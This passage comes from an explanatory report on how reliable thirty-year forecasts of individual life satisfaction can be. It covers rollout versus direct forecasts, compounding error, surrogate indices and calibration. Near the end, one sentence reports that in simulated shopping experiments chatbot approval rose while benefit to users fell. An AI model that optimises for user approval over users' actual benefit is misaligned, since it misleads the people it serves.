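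In the German panel, a direct thirty-year model can learn only from people interviewed between 1984 and 1994. A rollout can also learn from changes recorded last year, so it depends less on how people lived in the 1980s. But using one means assuming that 59-year-olds in 2055 will change the way 59-year-olds do now. Demographers make a similar assumption about births when they use the "freeze rates" method.

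### Which is more accurate?

Economists have the same choice when they forecast unemployment or prices. *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) describes it as a trade-off between bias and variance. If the one-step model is correct, a rollout ("iterated forecast" in economics) makes better use of the data because it estimates one small set of parameters precisely. If the one-step model is wrong, the rollout repeats its mistake at each step, while a direct forecast is fitted to the horizon being forecast. Theorists had mostly favoured direct forecasts because simple one-step models are unlikely to be correct.

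Marcellino, Stock and Watson tested this on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. They backtested both methods, moving the forecast origin forward month by month, mostly from 1979. The table gives the mean squared error of the direct forecast divided by that of the rollout, so numbers above 1 favour the rollout:

| Series | Past months used | 3 months ahead | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
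|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money (35) | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money (35) | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All others (135) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| All others (135) | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

Rollouts were usually more accurate than direct forecasts, and their advantage was larger at 24 months than at 3. We would expect the opposite if accumulating errors were the main problem. Direct forecasts were clearly more accurate only for prices, wages and money, and only when the models used four months of past data. In those series, older months still contain useful information, and a one-step model that leaves them out goes wrong at every step. Giving the rollout twelve months of data removed nearly all of the direct forecast's advantage.

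Life satisfaction probably resembles prices in this respect, because one answer is a noisy measure of someone's real level and older answers add information. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the problem mathematically for simple linear systems. Given enough data, one-step models had the lowest error when the measurements covered the system's full state. When the measurements were incomplete or noisy, direct forecasts could have much less bias.

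We can calculate the size of this bias for the stability model with a stable, a slow and a momentary part. With the illustrative values used earlier, answers correlate at 0.63 after one year and 0.35 after thirty. A rollout that uses only the latest answer multiplies the woman's distance from the average by 0.63 every year. After thirty years about a millionth of that distance is left, so if she answers 9 today, the rollout predicts the average of 6.75. A direct forecast would multiply her distance by 0.35 once and predict 7.5. The rollout's error arises because one answer doesn't show how much of her satisfaction is temperament and how much is a good month. A one-step model that used many earlier answers, or estimated the stable part separately, would largely avoid this error.

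### A small mistake in one number

Even a model of the right form can have a slightly wrong parameter. Let y(t) be how far a person is from their usual level in year t, and suppose that

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + e(t+1),

where a is the share of this year's distance that remains next year, and e is unpredictable noise. The units are chosen so that the noise has a variance of 1. Applying the equation twice gives

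y(t+2) = a²·y(t) + a·e(t+1) + e(t+2).

After h years, the best forecast is aʰ·y(t). The noise that has come in since has a variance of

1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾ = (1 − a²ʰ)/(1 − a²).

If a is 1, nothing pulls the person back to their usual level. The variance after h years is then h, so the typical error is √h, which reaches 5.5 after thirty years. If a is 0.95, the typical error is 3.1 after thirty years and never exceeds 1/√(1 − 0.95²), or about 3.2.

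The difference also shows up in real data. *Leaky-integrator reconstruction* (2026) compares neural networks that predict changes and add them up with networks that predict the level itself, on sixteen datasets. After 336 steps, the error had grown to 14 times its one-step size in the networks that add up changes, and to 5 times in those that predict the level. None of the datasets is about wellbeing, but the result suggests that modellers should be wary of adding up thirty predicted changes in satisfaction.

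Now suppose that a is really 0.95 but the model uses 0.90, perhaps because people's satisfaction was less persistent in an older cohort. The model's forecasts return to the usual level too fast, and its intervals are too narrow because it underestimates how long each year's noise will last. Averaged over people with typical starting points, its 95% intervals perform like this:

| Years ahead | Typical error the model states | Real typical error | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
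|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 94.7% |
| 5 | 1.85 | 2.11 | 91.4% |
| 10 | 2.15 | 2.69 | 88.3% |
| 20 | 2.28 | 3.08 | 85.2% |
| 30 | 2.29 | 3.18 | 84.3% |

The one-year intervals have 94.7% coverage, very close to the intended 95%. A modeller who checked only this coverage would need more than 20,000 independent forecasts to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. Re-estimating *a* from new data would be a much better check, because about 160 one-year changes could distinguish *a* = 0.95 from *a* = 0.90 if the levels were measured without noise.

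Coverage in this example levels off at about 84% because both the real and stated errors approach a limit. The same mistake lowers coverage more when a is closer to 1. If the true value is 0.99 and the model uses 0.94, coverage is still 93.5% after one year but falls to 63% after thirty. Slow processes, such as a gradual decline in health, are therefore the riskiest to predict year by year with a slightly wrong model.

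Shorter steps can increase the accumulated error. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) points out that finer data provide more observations but also require more steps to cover the same period. A yearly model reaches 2056 in 30 steps and a monthly one in 360. With a yearly persistence of 0.95, about 21% of today's distance remains after thirty years. A model that underestimates persistence by 0.005 per step would put this at 18% with yearly steps, but at 4% with monthly steps. More observations reduce the random part of an estimation error, but they don't remove bias from leaving something out of the model.

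### Predictions as input

The equation above leaves out another problem with rollouts. The model is trained only on real histories, but during a rollout it predicts from histories that it partly generated itself, and these can drift away from anything in the training data. Suppose it slightly overestimates how often people change jobs. By 2045 the simulated woman may have had fourteen jobs in five cities, and hardly anyone in the panel has lived like that. The model's prediction for 2046 is then close to guesswork, and it becomes the input for 2047.

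Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert, have worked out how quickly errors can build up. A program that copies a good driver sees almost no examples of a car at the edge of the road, so if it drifts there it may fail to steer back. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the bound on such errors grows with the square of the number of steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result that a program that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps when it acts by itself.

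With a 1% error rate and thirty steps, T²ε is 9. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the expected number of mistakes would be 30 × 0.01, or 0.3. The 1% is an average over all thirty steps, so in the worst case the first step accounts for all of it and goes wrong 30% of the time. If the program never recovers, it then gets all thirty steps wrong, and the expected number of mistakes is 0.3 × 30, or 9. If the risk is 1% at every step instead, the expected number is at most 0.01 × (30 + 29 + … + 1), or 4.65.

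The bound rests on several assumptions. The penalty for any single step is at most 1. The error rate is measured in the situations the expert encounters, not those the program reaches. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states that the expert is also assumed to be deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same situation. The bound allows for the worst case, in which one mistake makes every later step go wrong. If the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, Ross and colleagues show that the total penalty can grow in proportion to T instead, provided that the program's error rate is low in the situations it reaches.

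Two people with identical records can go on to live very differently, so a life-course model should be judged on its probabilities, not on whether it names the correct next event. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier result for models that learn by maximising the probability of the real sequences, as language models do. The guaranteed quality of the generated sequences does not get worse with length if the model can represent the true process. Otherwise, error can grow with length even when a good model was available. They also prove that this limit applies to any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each step.

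No survey records everything that shapes a life, so a model of people's lives almost certainly falls into the second case. Still worse outcomes are possible in theory. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which the error grows exponentially with the number of steps, however long the demonstrations are. These results describe what can happen, but how often it happens in forecasts of wellbeing depends on whether lives, and the models of them, return to their earlier course after a disturbance.

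### Ratings settle, events pile up

Satisfaction ratings probably do largely correct themselves. Someone who has a miserable year tends to return towards their usual level, and a model that has learned this will also pull a mistaken prediction back towards that level. In the illustrative stability model, the answers have a standard deviation of 1.77 points. If the forecaster knows the stable part of a person's satisfaction and the current state of the slow part, the typical error is 1.2 points after one year, 1.4 after five and still 1.4 after thirty.

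Errors in event counts have no such ceiling, because nothing brings a count back down. If a model puts the yearly risk of divorce at 2% when it is really 1%, it will predict ten extra divorces per 1,000 married people in the first year, and close to 300 extra over thirty years if those who divorce soon remarry. Even if the model has the right risk, chance makes the total harder to predict over longer periods. If each year is independent of the others, the typical error in a person's predicted number of job changes grows with the square root of the number of years predicted.

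Predicting an event at the wrong time can also cause other errors. If the simulated woman has a child at 38 and the real one has hers at 31, the simulation will have an 11-year-old at home in 2045, when the real child is turning 18. The model may predict the wrong working hours, income and housing for years before and after 2045. LifeSentence, a language model that writes German life histories one event at a time, can make this kind of error with each one.

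The two kinds of error are connected because some events change the level to which satisfaction returns. If a chronic illness permanently lowers a person's usual satisfaction by half a point, a rollout that misses the illness will keep returning to a level half a point too high. The ceiling of 1.4 points therefore holds only if the stable part of satisfaction does not change. No one has yet measured how much of the long-range error in life satisfaction comes from missed events.

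Rollouts do have an advantage over separate direct forecasts for each year, which don't show how outcomes in different years are related. Because rollouts produce whole paths, they can give the probability that the woman will spend at least five years unemployed, or that two illnesses will overlap. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) makes this case for forecasts of disease counts, where simulated paths also give totals over several weeks. For its type of model, the error in the predicted distribution grows no faster than the square root of the horizon, and a direct version did worse at every horizon. But these forecasts covered weeks, and the number of cases in an area is much more regular than one person's history.

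### Overconfidence in long forecasts

A rollout's uncertainty estimates can also be wrong. The best direct evidence comes from general-purpose forecasting models, which companies train on huge collections of time series to forecast new series without further training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested the calibration of five such models and two older methods on six datasets, ranging from hourly counts of online reviews to monthly counts of US patents.

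They checked whether outcomes fell below each predicted level as often as the model expected. For example, when a model gives a 30% chance that an outcome will fall below some level, that should happen 30% of the time. For the five newer models, the average gap between the expected and actual percentages was close to or below 5 percentage points on most datasets, even 64 steps ahead. These models were not consistently overconfident or underconfident.

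The picture changed at 256 steps. Most of the models produce a block of future values at once, and must then feed that block back in to get the next. Every model that worked in this way was overconfident. The researchers compared three ways of feeding predictions back:

- The naive method feeds back only the middle or average forecast.
- Branching runs the model separately on a high, a low and several intermediate forecasts, then merges the results.
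- The trajectory method draws a random value from the forecast at each step and continues from it. Repeating this, 100 times in the study, gives 100 possible futures.

The equation with a = 0.95 shows the weakness of the naive method. Suppose the model has exactly the right parameter but uses each year's average forecast as the next year's input, as if it were certain. Each interval then allows for only one year of noise. After thirty years, the model's estimate of its typical error is 1, but the real one is 3.1, and its 95% intervals contain just 47% of outcomes. Drawing random trajectories instead would restore coverage to 95%.

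In the tests by Adler and colleagues, trajectories were generally better calibrated than branching, and longer blocks better than shorter ones. With branching and blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the share of outcomes inside the stated intervals was often more than 15 percentage points too low. Two models that could produce all 256 steps without feeding predictions back in tended to be better calibrated, and were neither clearly overconfident nor underconfident.

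How much can change over the forecast period matters more than the number of steps, so a forecast of 30 yearly steps is not necessarily more reliable than one of 64 or 256 shorter steps. For the hourly reviews, 64 steps cover less than three days. For the patents, they cover more than five years, and all seven methods were overconfident at that length, with average gaps of 15 to 26 points. Of the six datasets, the patent series are the most like wellbeing data because they change slowly and cover decades of social and economic history, but they were too short for the 256-step test.

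### Delphi-2M and twenty years of simulated illness

The most thorough test of rollouts on individual lives concerns illness. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a small language model trained on the medical histories of 402,799 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Each history lists the person's diagnoses, their age when each first appeared, their sex, and rough measures of weight, smoking and drinking.

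Delphi-2M moves from event to event instead of from year to year. At each point it estimates a rate for death and for each of more than 1,000 diseases. To continue a history, it uses each rate to draw a random waiting time. The event with the shortest waiting time happens next, at the end of that wait. The model adds that event to the history and repeats the procedure.

The researchers measured discrimination with the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a person who later gets a disease than to a similar person who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. On single predictions, not rollouts, Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76 for people of the same sex and similar age, and about 0.70 when it could use only information from at least ten years before the diagnosis.

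To test rollouts, Shmatko and colleagues took about 63,600 people who were not in the model's training data, cut off their histories at age 60 and used the model to generate one future for each. The simulated rates of disease at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones for the group as a whole, but the forecasts for individuals were much weaker. In the first simulated year, 17% of the generated diagnoses were correct, and twenty years later fewer than 14% were. Predictions based on age and sex alone were correct 12–13% of the time, so the model's advantage over this benchmark shrank from about four or five percentage points to one or two.

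Drawing one random future per person is a harsh test, since even a perfect model would often draw the wrong one. But the comparison with age and sex is fair, and it suggests that after twenty years a person's medical history has lost most of its value for predicting when later illnesses will occur. The group result shows that errors did not build up enough to distort the totals. Those totals could be of some use to a health service planning for 2045, but not to an individual patient.

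The researchers also tested the model on 1.93 million people in Denmark without retraining it. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a matching British test. This is good evidence that what the model learned carries over to another country, but it is little evidence about accuracy over long horizons, because the researchers used histories up to the start of 2016, skipped a year and scored predictions of diagnoses made in 2017.

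The calibration results have a similar limit. Predicted rates closely matched observed ones in each five-year age group, but that check used predictions made less than a year earlier. The match at ages 70 to 75 shows that average rates stay about right after ten to fifteen years of simulation. It doesn't show whether, among people the model gives a 30% chance of heart disease by 75, about 30% get it.

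The twenty-year test also used new people from the same period as the training data, so it doesn't show how well the model would handle changes over time, which a real forecast would face. As with the German panel's recalled histories, the data contain no deaths before recruitment, which was mostly between the ages of 40 and 70. The model also learned quirks of the records. For people with any other hospital record, it predicts blood poisoning at eight times the rate it does for people without one, partly because some people's hospital records are missing from the data. In a rollout, the error from a quirk like this could grow, since one simulated hospital diagnosis would raise the predicted risk of the next.

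### What helps, and how much

The most obvious remedy is to predict several years at a time. A model that predicts in ten-year blocks needs to feed its output back only twice to reach 2056. Adler and colleagues found that longer blocks reduced overconfidence, but they note as a drawback that their models treat the steps within a block as independent of one another. A model of people's lives built this way could predict that a woman will divorce in 2031 and celebrate an anniversary with the same husband in 2033, and the next block would start from that impossible history.

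Longer blocks don't always improve accuracy either. *To See Far, Look Close* (Ma, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of model on data such as electricity use, traffic and weather. Models trained to predict short blocks, then rolled out, often beat models trained on the full horizon. The researchers argue that errors in the distant future dominate the training of a long-horizon model, so it learns the near future badly. They measured the accuracy of single-number forecasts, not the width of intervals, so this does not contradict the calibration result. But a modeller still has to test block lengths instead of assuming that longer is better. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) develops another approach, in which the model takes the horizon as an input and can produce a forecast for any date. To forecast thirty years ahead, it would still need thirty-year outcomes, as any direct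 forecast does.

Another remedy is to train the model on histories it has generated, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Ross and colleagues do this with a method called DAgger. The program acts, an expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the program trains on the answers. This worked well in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros. No expert can supply such answers for life histories. If the model predicts that a woman will divorce at 35 and she stays married, nobody knows what she would have done at 36 if she had divorced.

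A related method, Data as Demonstrator, avoids the need for an expert by using the real next value as the target. This makes sense for a satisfaction rating, because a model that has drifted to 8 when the person really answered 6 can learn to come back down. It may train the model badly on events. If the model has predicted a divorce that didn't happen, it would learn to continue a divorced woman's history with a married woman's next year. Modellers can also train a one-step model to minimise its error over many steps. Somalwar and colleagues found that this loses some accuracy when the ordinary one-step model already has the right form, so it is useful as protection against a wrong model.

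Sampling many trajectories is the easiest of these remedies to recommend. It keeps the uncertainty from earlier steps, and it would turn LifeSentence's single future into a range of futures. But it doesn't correct errors in the model that generates the trajectories. In the example where the true persistence is 0.95 and the assumed persistence is 0.90, 95% intervals from a million sampled paths would still contain only 84% of outcomes after thirty years. Sampling more paths would estimate those intervals more precisely without bringing their coverage closer to 95%.

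Finally, modellers should score each horizon separately. An average over all thirty years would hide the pattern in the coverage table, where the first year looks fine but the tenth does not. Comparing the rollout with a direct forecast at the longest horizon that has outcomes is also useful. In the stability example, the rollout keeps 10% of a person's distance from the average after five years, while a direct forecast keeps 46%. A gap that large shows that the one-step model is missing something, twenty-five years before the thirty-year outcomes are known.

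## Using early results in place of late ones

A government that offers a programme to 1,000 people chosen at random can find out within a year whether they became more satisfied than a control group, but it may take decades to find out whether the difference lasted. Similarly, cancer researchers often report that a drug shrinks tumours years before they know whether it helps patients live longer. Tumour size is then a surrogate, an early measurement that researchers use in place of a later outcome.

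A single early measurement can easily miss part of what matters later. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines many early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. Economists and technology companies now use versions of this method.

### How the surrogate index works

The method needs two datasets. One comes from the new experiment and records who received the programme and how everyone was doing early on. The other is older and includes both the same early measurements and the late outcome. Nobody in the older data needs to have taken part in the programme.

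1. In the older data, learn how the early measurements predict the late outcome.
2. Apply that prediction to everyone in the new experiment. Each person's predicted outcome is their surrogate index.
3. Subtract the untreated group's average index from the treated group's. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

With a linear regression, researchers estimate the programme's late effect by multiplying its effect on each early measurement by that measurement's coefficient in the older data, then adding the results.

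Let W be whether a person received the programme, S their early measurements, X their background before it began, Y the late outcome, and P the dataset they belong to. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Random assignment makes the comparison of early results fair, but the step from early to late rests on two further assumptions:

- **Surrogacy**, W ⊥ Y | S, X. Within the experiment, among people with the same early results and background, knowing who received the programme says nothing more about how they end up.
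- **Comparability**, P ⊥ Y | S, X. People with the same early results and background have the same range of late outcomes in both datasets. Cohort shift breaks this assumption.

Researchers can't test either assumption with these two datasets, because nobody in them has both a known treatment and a known late outcome.

### Nine years of job training

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme for people on welfare. In Riverside, a randomised trial offered the programme to 4,405 people and withheld it from 1,040. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the share in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results and tried to recover that figure from the early ones, using data on 13,725 people at three other sites as the older data.

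| Quarters of early results used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

A forecast that assumed the effect of the first six quarters would continue would have been almost twice the real figure. The index came within 0.3 points because it used data from the other sites, which showed the way early employment tends to fade.

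The test is slightly easier than it looks because the nine-year average includes the six quarters the researchers had already seen. Over the remaining thirty quarters, the index's estimate was still very close to the actual effect, at about 5.0 points compared with 5.3.

Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could also check the assumptions. With six quarters of results, surrogacy held up well but comparability did not. People in Riverside ended up with different employment rates from people elsewhere with the same early results and background, though the difference was only about one percentage point and mattered little here. Both assumptions are still needed, because without surrogacy, six quarters of results are compatible with any long-term effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, and without comparability, with any from −7.6 to +19.4.

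Athey and colleagues accept that people will doubt surrogacy in any single application. They propose a public library that records which early measurements have matched which late effects in past studies. GAIN would be one of the entries on employment.

### A course that people pay for later

Suppose a retraining course raises participants' life satisfaction from 6.5 to 7.0 after one year. In older data, each extra point of satisfaction at one year goes with 0.4 extra points at ten years. The index therefore predicts a ten-year effect of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 points.

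Now suppose that participants borrowed €10,000 to attend and repayments start in the third year. By the tenth year, the debt lowers their wellbeing by 0.3 points. The real effect is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the course has left them worse off, but the index still shows a gain. A larger experiment would not correct this error and would make the researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

Adding debt to the early measurements would solve this. If, among people in the older data who were equally satisfied at one year, each extra €1,000 of debt goes with 0.03 points less satisfaction ten years later, the index becomes 0.2 − 10 × 0.03 = −0.1. But researchers have to think of debt in advance, and the older survey has to have asked about it.

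### Temperament and noise

Surrogacy can fail even if the programme affects the late result only through the early one. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives an example. Let T be 1 for people in the programme and 0 for everyone else, and let U be a hidden trait, such as a cheerful temperament. The early result is S = T + U and the late one is Y = S + U. Substituting U = S − T gives Y = 2S − T. Among people with the same early result, those in the programme have a late result one point lower, because more of their early result came from the programme and less from their temperament. The programme's real late effect is 1, but an index fitted to older data without the programme, where Y = 2S, would predict an effect of 2.

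This is a serious problem for life satisfaction, because much of the long-run correlation between people's answers may come from temperament. In the illustrative stability model from earlier, where the slow part loses a fifth of itself each year, answers 29 years apart correlate at 0.35. If a programme raises the satisfaction of the 30-year-old woman by half a point at 31, the index predicts a gain of 0.18 at 60, whatever the programme did to her:

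| What the programme raised by 0.5 points | Predicted gain at 60 | Real gain at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The momentary part | 0.18 | 0 |
| The slow part | 0.18 | Less than 0.001 |
| The stable part | 0.18 | 0.5 |

Asking her again would help more than asking more people once. By 35, a gain in the slow part would have shrunk to 0.2 points, while a gain in the stable part would still be 0.5.

Noise in the early answers adds an error of its own, which Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, work out. If k early measurements all reflect the same real level, with independent noise of equal size, the index shrinks the late effect by the factor

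kσ²ₛ / (kσ²ₛ + σ²ₑ),

where σ²ₛ is the variance of the real level and σ²ₑ that of the noise. For a single question with a reliability of 0.7, the factor is 0.7. If a real point at one year is worth 0.4 points at ten, the index would predict 0.14 for a half-point gain when the right answer is 0.20. Three such questions would bring the prediction to 0.175. More questions reduce only this error, because Lal and colleagues still assume that the programme affects the late outcome entirely through the real level that the questions measure.

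### Nine trials with known answers

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the index on nine randomised trials in poorer countries. The programmes included cash grants, deworming pills and psychotherapy for mothers, and long-run outcomes were measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. For each outcome, the researchers measured the real effect using the late results, then hid those results and estimated the effect again from earlier survey rounds.

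Effects in these trials averaged 0.105 standard deviations. The index fell short by about 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations on average, depending on how the researchers built the prediction, so it missed about half to two-thirds of the average effect. Conditions were favourable because Bernard and colleagues trained the index on each trial's own control group, which nearly guarantees that the people in the training data are comparable to those treated. In practice, a user would have to train it on data from other people, usually from an earlier period.

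They suggest two causes, one of which is that the index omits some of the routes by which a treatment affects the later outcome. If deworming raises later income partly through schooling and partly through social skills, an index without social skills counts only part of the gain. Such omissions lead to underestimates when the missing routes work in the same direction as the measured ones, as they often might.

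The other suggested cause, that the predictions were too close to the average, is a weaker explanation. Predicted outcomes did vary far less than real ones, for both treated and untreated people, but any good forecast varies less than the outcomes do, as the shrunken forecasts earlier showed. And if the early measurements captured the whole effect, the difference between the two groups' predicted averages would still be correct. Noise of the kind Lal and colleagues describe is a better reason to expect shrinkage.

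Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on a programme's benefit. That may be fair on average, but it is risky for any one programme. With one of their better methods, the bias averaged −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If biases follow a bell curve, about three in ten estimates would be too high.

The index's bias had no detectable relation to how well it predicted individuals' outcomes, even though correlations between predicted and real outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92. A model can use facts that the programme never changes to predict very accurately who will do well.

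Second, it is unclear whether the index's errors grow with the length of the forecast. The typical size of the error grew by 0.006 to 0.009 standard deviations for each extra year between the early measurements and the outcome, but this growth was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with no growth, but also with growth of 0.006 a year, which would add 0.15 standard deviations over 25 years, more than the average effect. Researchers also tend to run long follow-ups where early effects looked strong and likely to last, so the index may perform better in these trials than it would elsewhere.

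### Broken assumptions and proposed repairs

Work from 2026 mostly addresses what to do when surrogacy fails. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026) analyses the resulting bias using the gap in expected late outcomes between treated and untreated people with the same early results and background. That gap is zero when surrogacy holds. To measure it, researchers need late outcomes from people whose treatment they know.

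Even with such outcomes, a harmful gap can go undetected. Chen used data from a marketing experiment on 64,000 customers, with an index of website visits and similar signals standing in for purchases. The index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% intervals contained the right answer only 7.2% of the time. A test designed to detect the problem did so in 11% of random splits of the data. The test did detect a violation in an experiment on 14 million users. In Chen's simulations, larger samples let the test detect smaller violations, but it still missed some harmful ones because the index's intervals also narrowed, so a smaller error could make them miss the right answer.

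Chen recommends a method called PPI++ as the main analysis. It starts from the effect among people whose outcomes have arrived, then adjusts it using predictions for everyone. Errors in the predictions largely cancel, provided the people with known outcomes are a random sample of everyone in the study. The method suits an online shop that enrols customers over four weeks and waits two weeks for each purchase. In a thirty-year study, it would have no outcomes to start from for the first thirty years.

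Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, address hidden traits by using other measurements, such as test scores from before a programme, as indirect evidence of them. Their test case is Job Corps, an American training programme that lowered participants' early earnings because they were in class instead of at work. Able people tend to earn more both early and late, so low early earnings pulled down the ordinary index's forecast, and it substantially underestimated the programme's benefit. Hung and Chen's index came much closer to the real effect, though with larger margins of error. It still assumes that the programme affects later results only through the early measurements, so it would have missed the debt in the retraining example.

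Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, avoid the surrogacy assumption by learning from whole experiments instead of individuals. They used 196 past experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to learn how effects in the first 20 days predicted effects at day 55, giving priority to experiments whose early effects had followed a similar course. Their method predicted late effects more accurately than comparable methods based on outcome levels. It also addresses the temperament problem most directly, because it models how effects last and not how people differ. But it needs dozens of finished experiments, and wellbeing researchers have very few that ran for decades.

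### The same early change, different late ones

An early result can serve as a surrogate for a late one only if the cause of an early change does not matter once researchers know its size. Research on adaptation, the tendency of life satisfaction to return towards its earlier level after an event, suggests that the cause matters a great deal.

Much of this evidence comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel. The psychologist Richard Lucas and colleagues found in 2003 that people became more satisfied around the time they married, then on average drifted back towards their earlier level within a few years. In 2004 they found that people who lost a job on average regained only part of their lost satisfaction, even after finding work again. Lucas reported in 2007 that long-term disability was associated with a large and lasting drop in satisfaction. The economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh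 Powdthavee found more recovery in British data. They estimated in 2008 that people regained about half of the loss after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one.

An index based only on satisfaction at one year would multiply all these changes by the same number. It would overestimate the lasting benefit of marriage and underestimate the lasting harm of disability. Including the event itself among the early measurements would help, as long as the older data contain enough people who went through it. These studies are observational, though, and people who marry or lose jobs differ from those who don't in ways that may also affect how their satisfaction changes afterward.

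Moving to Opportunity, which began in 1994, is a rare experiment with a late measure of wellbeing. The US government held a lottery among about 4,600 families in public housing in five cities and offered winners vouchers to move to neighbourhoods with less poverty. Four to seven years later, Kling, Liebman and Katz (2007) found no clear gain in adults' earnings or employment, but their mental health had improved. After 10 to 15 years, Ludwig and colleagues (2012) still found no economic gain, but adults who had been offered the vouchers reported greater subjective wellbeing. A fall of 13 percentage points in neighbourhood poverty raised subjective wellbeing by an amount equal to the gap in wellbeing between people whose incomes differ by $13,000 a year.

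An index built from early earnings and employment would have predicted roughly no benefit, whereas early mental health would have correctly predicted the direction of the effect. This is only one experiment, and its early and late surveys used different questions, so it can't provide a reliable estimate of how much of an early gain in mental health turns into later wellbeing.

### Advice from a chatbot

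Early and late results can differ within weeks. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which researchers randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score and measured it before the conversation, straight afterwards, and two to three weeks later. About 95% of participants returned for the last measurement.

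Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). Anyone using the first result as a surrogate for the later one would have reported a harm that disappeared within three weeks.

Luettgau and colleagues also write that the conversations "temporarily boosted well-being". The two findings are compatible if both groups felt better than before and the hobby group improved more. Because everyone talked to the chatbot, the trial can't show what would have happened to people who had no conversation.

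Whether people acted on the advice was another early signal that could mislead. At the follow-up, about three quarters of the advice group said they had acted on it, and their wellbeing had improved more than that of people who hadn't. People who followed suggestions about hobbies also improved more than those who didn't. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

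### Which early measures carry information

People who are more satisfied with their lives at one time tend to be more satisfied later. The Finnish twins' answers correlated at 0.30 across fifteen years. This does not show that a programme's early effect on satisfaction predicts its late effect, and the findings on marriage and disability suggest that how the two effects are related depends on what the programme changed.

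The case for using early results is better for disability and unemployment, since panels have followed people for years after both and found that much of the loss of wellbeing remains. Moving to Opportunity provides some experimental support for using early mental health. Of the nine trials of Bernard and colleagues, only the one on psychotherapy in Pakistan had a main outcome close to wellbeing, the severity of depression. The others mostly concerned income, spending, profits or schooling. The surrogate index's best results are therefore about work and money, and Moving to Opportunity is a reason not to assume that wellbeing changes with them.

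Chatbot developers have assumed, without showing it, that the usual early signals can substitute for measures of late wellbeing. These signals include approval of a reply, continued use, willingness to follow advice and mood at the end of a conversation. In the British trial, mood was a poor guide to wellbeing over three weeks, and in Liang and colleagues' simulated shopping experiments, approval rose while benefit fell. To find better signals, a developer could put users into randomised groups, ask them about their life satisfaction and mental health several times over a few years, and see which early differences between the groups last. This would begin the library that Athey and colleagues propose, though its entries would cover wellbeing over five years and not yet over thirty.

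## What accuracy over a few years says about accuracy over decades

Suppose a developer releases a model in 2026 and spends the next five years checking its forecasts of life satisfaction against the answers of thousands of people. The forecasts do well. The woman who was 30 in 2026 is now 35, and the developer wants her to trust the model's forecast for 2056 too. The argument for doing so has three premises:

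1. The model is calibrated over short horizons.
2. The causes that shape people's satisfaction over a few years also shape it over decades.
3. The developer knows how fast the model's errors grow as the horizon gets longer.

If all three premises are true, she can trust the long forecast about as much as its stated margin of error suggests. But five years of good scores directly support only the premise about calibration, and being well calibrated is less of an achievement than it sounds.

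### Calibrated forecasts with no information in them

As an earlier example showed, a model that gives everybody the same probability can be perfectly calibrated. If the share of people who end up satisfied doesn't change, such a model is as well calibrated over thirty years as over two.

Forecasters can also get good accuracy scores without any insight. If an event happens to 10% of people, always forecasting 10% gives a mean squared error of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, which is much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares language models with the base rate, meaning how often such events happen, to judge whether they show any insight.

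Meteorologists separate these qualities by splitting the mean squared error into three terms:

mean squared error = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

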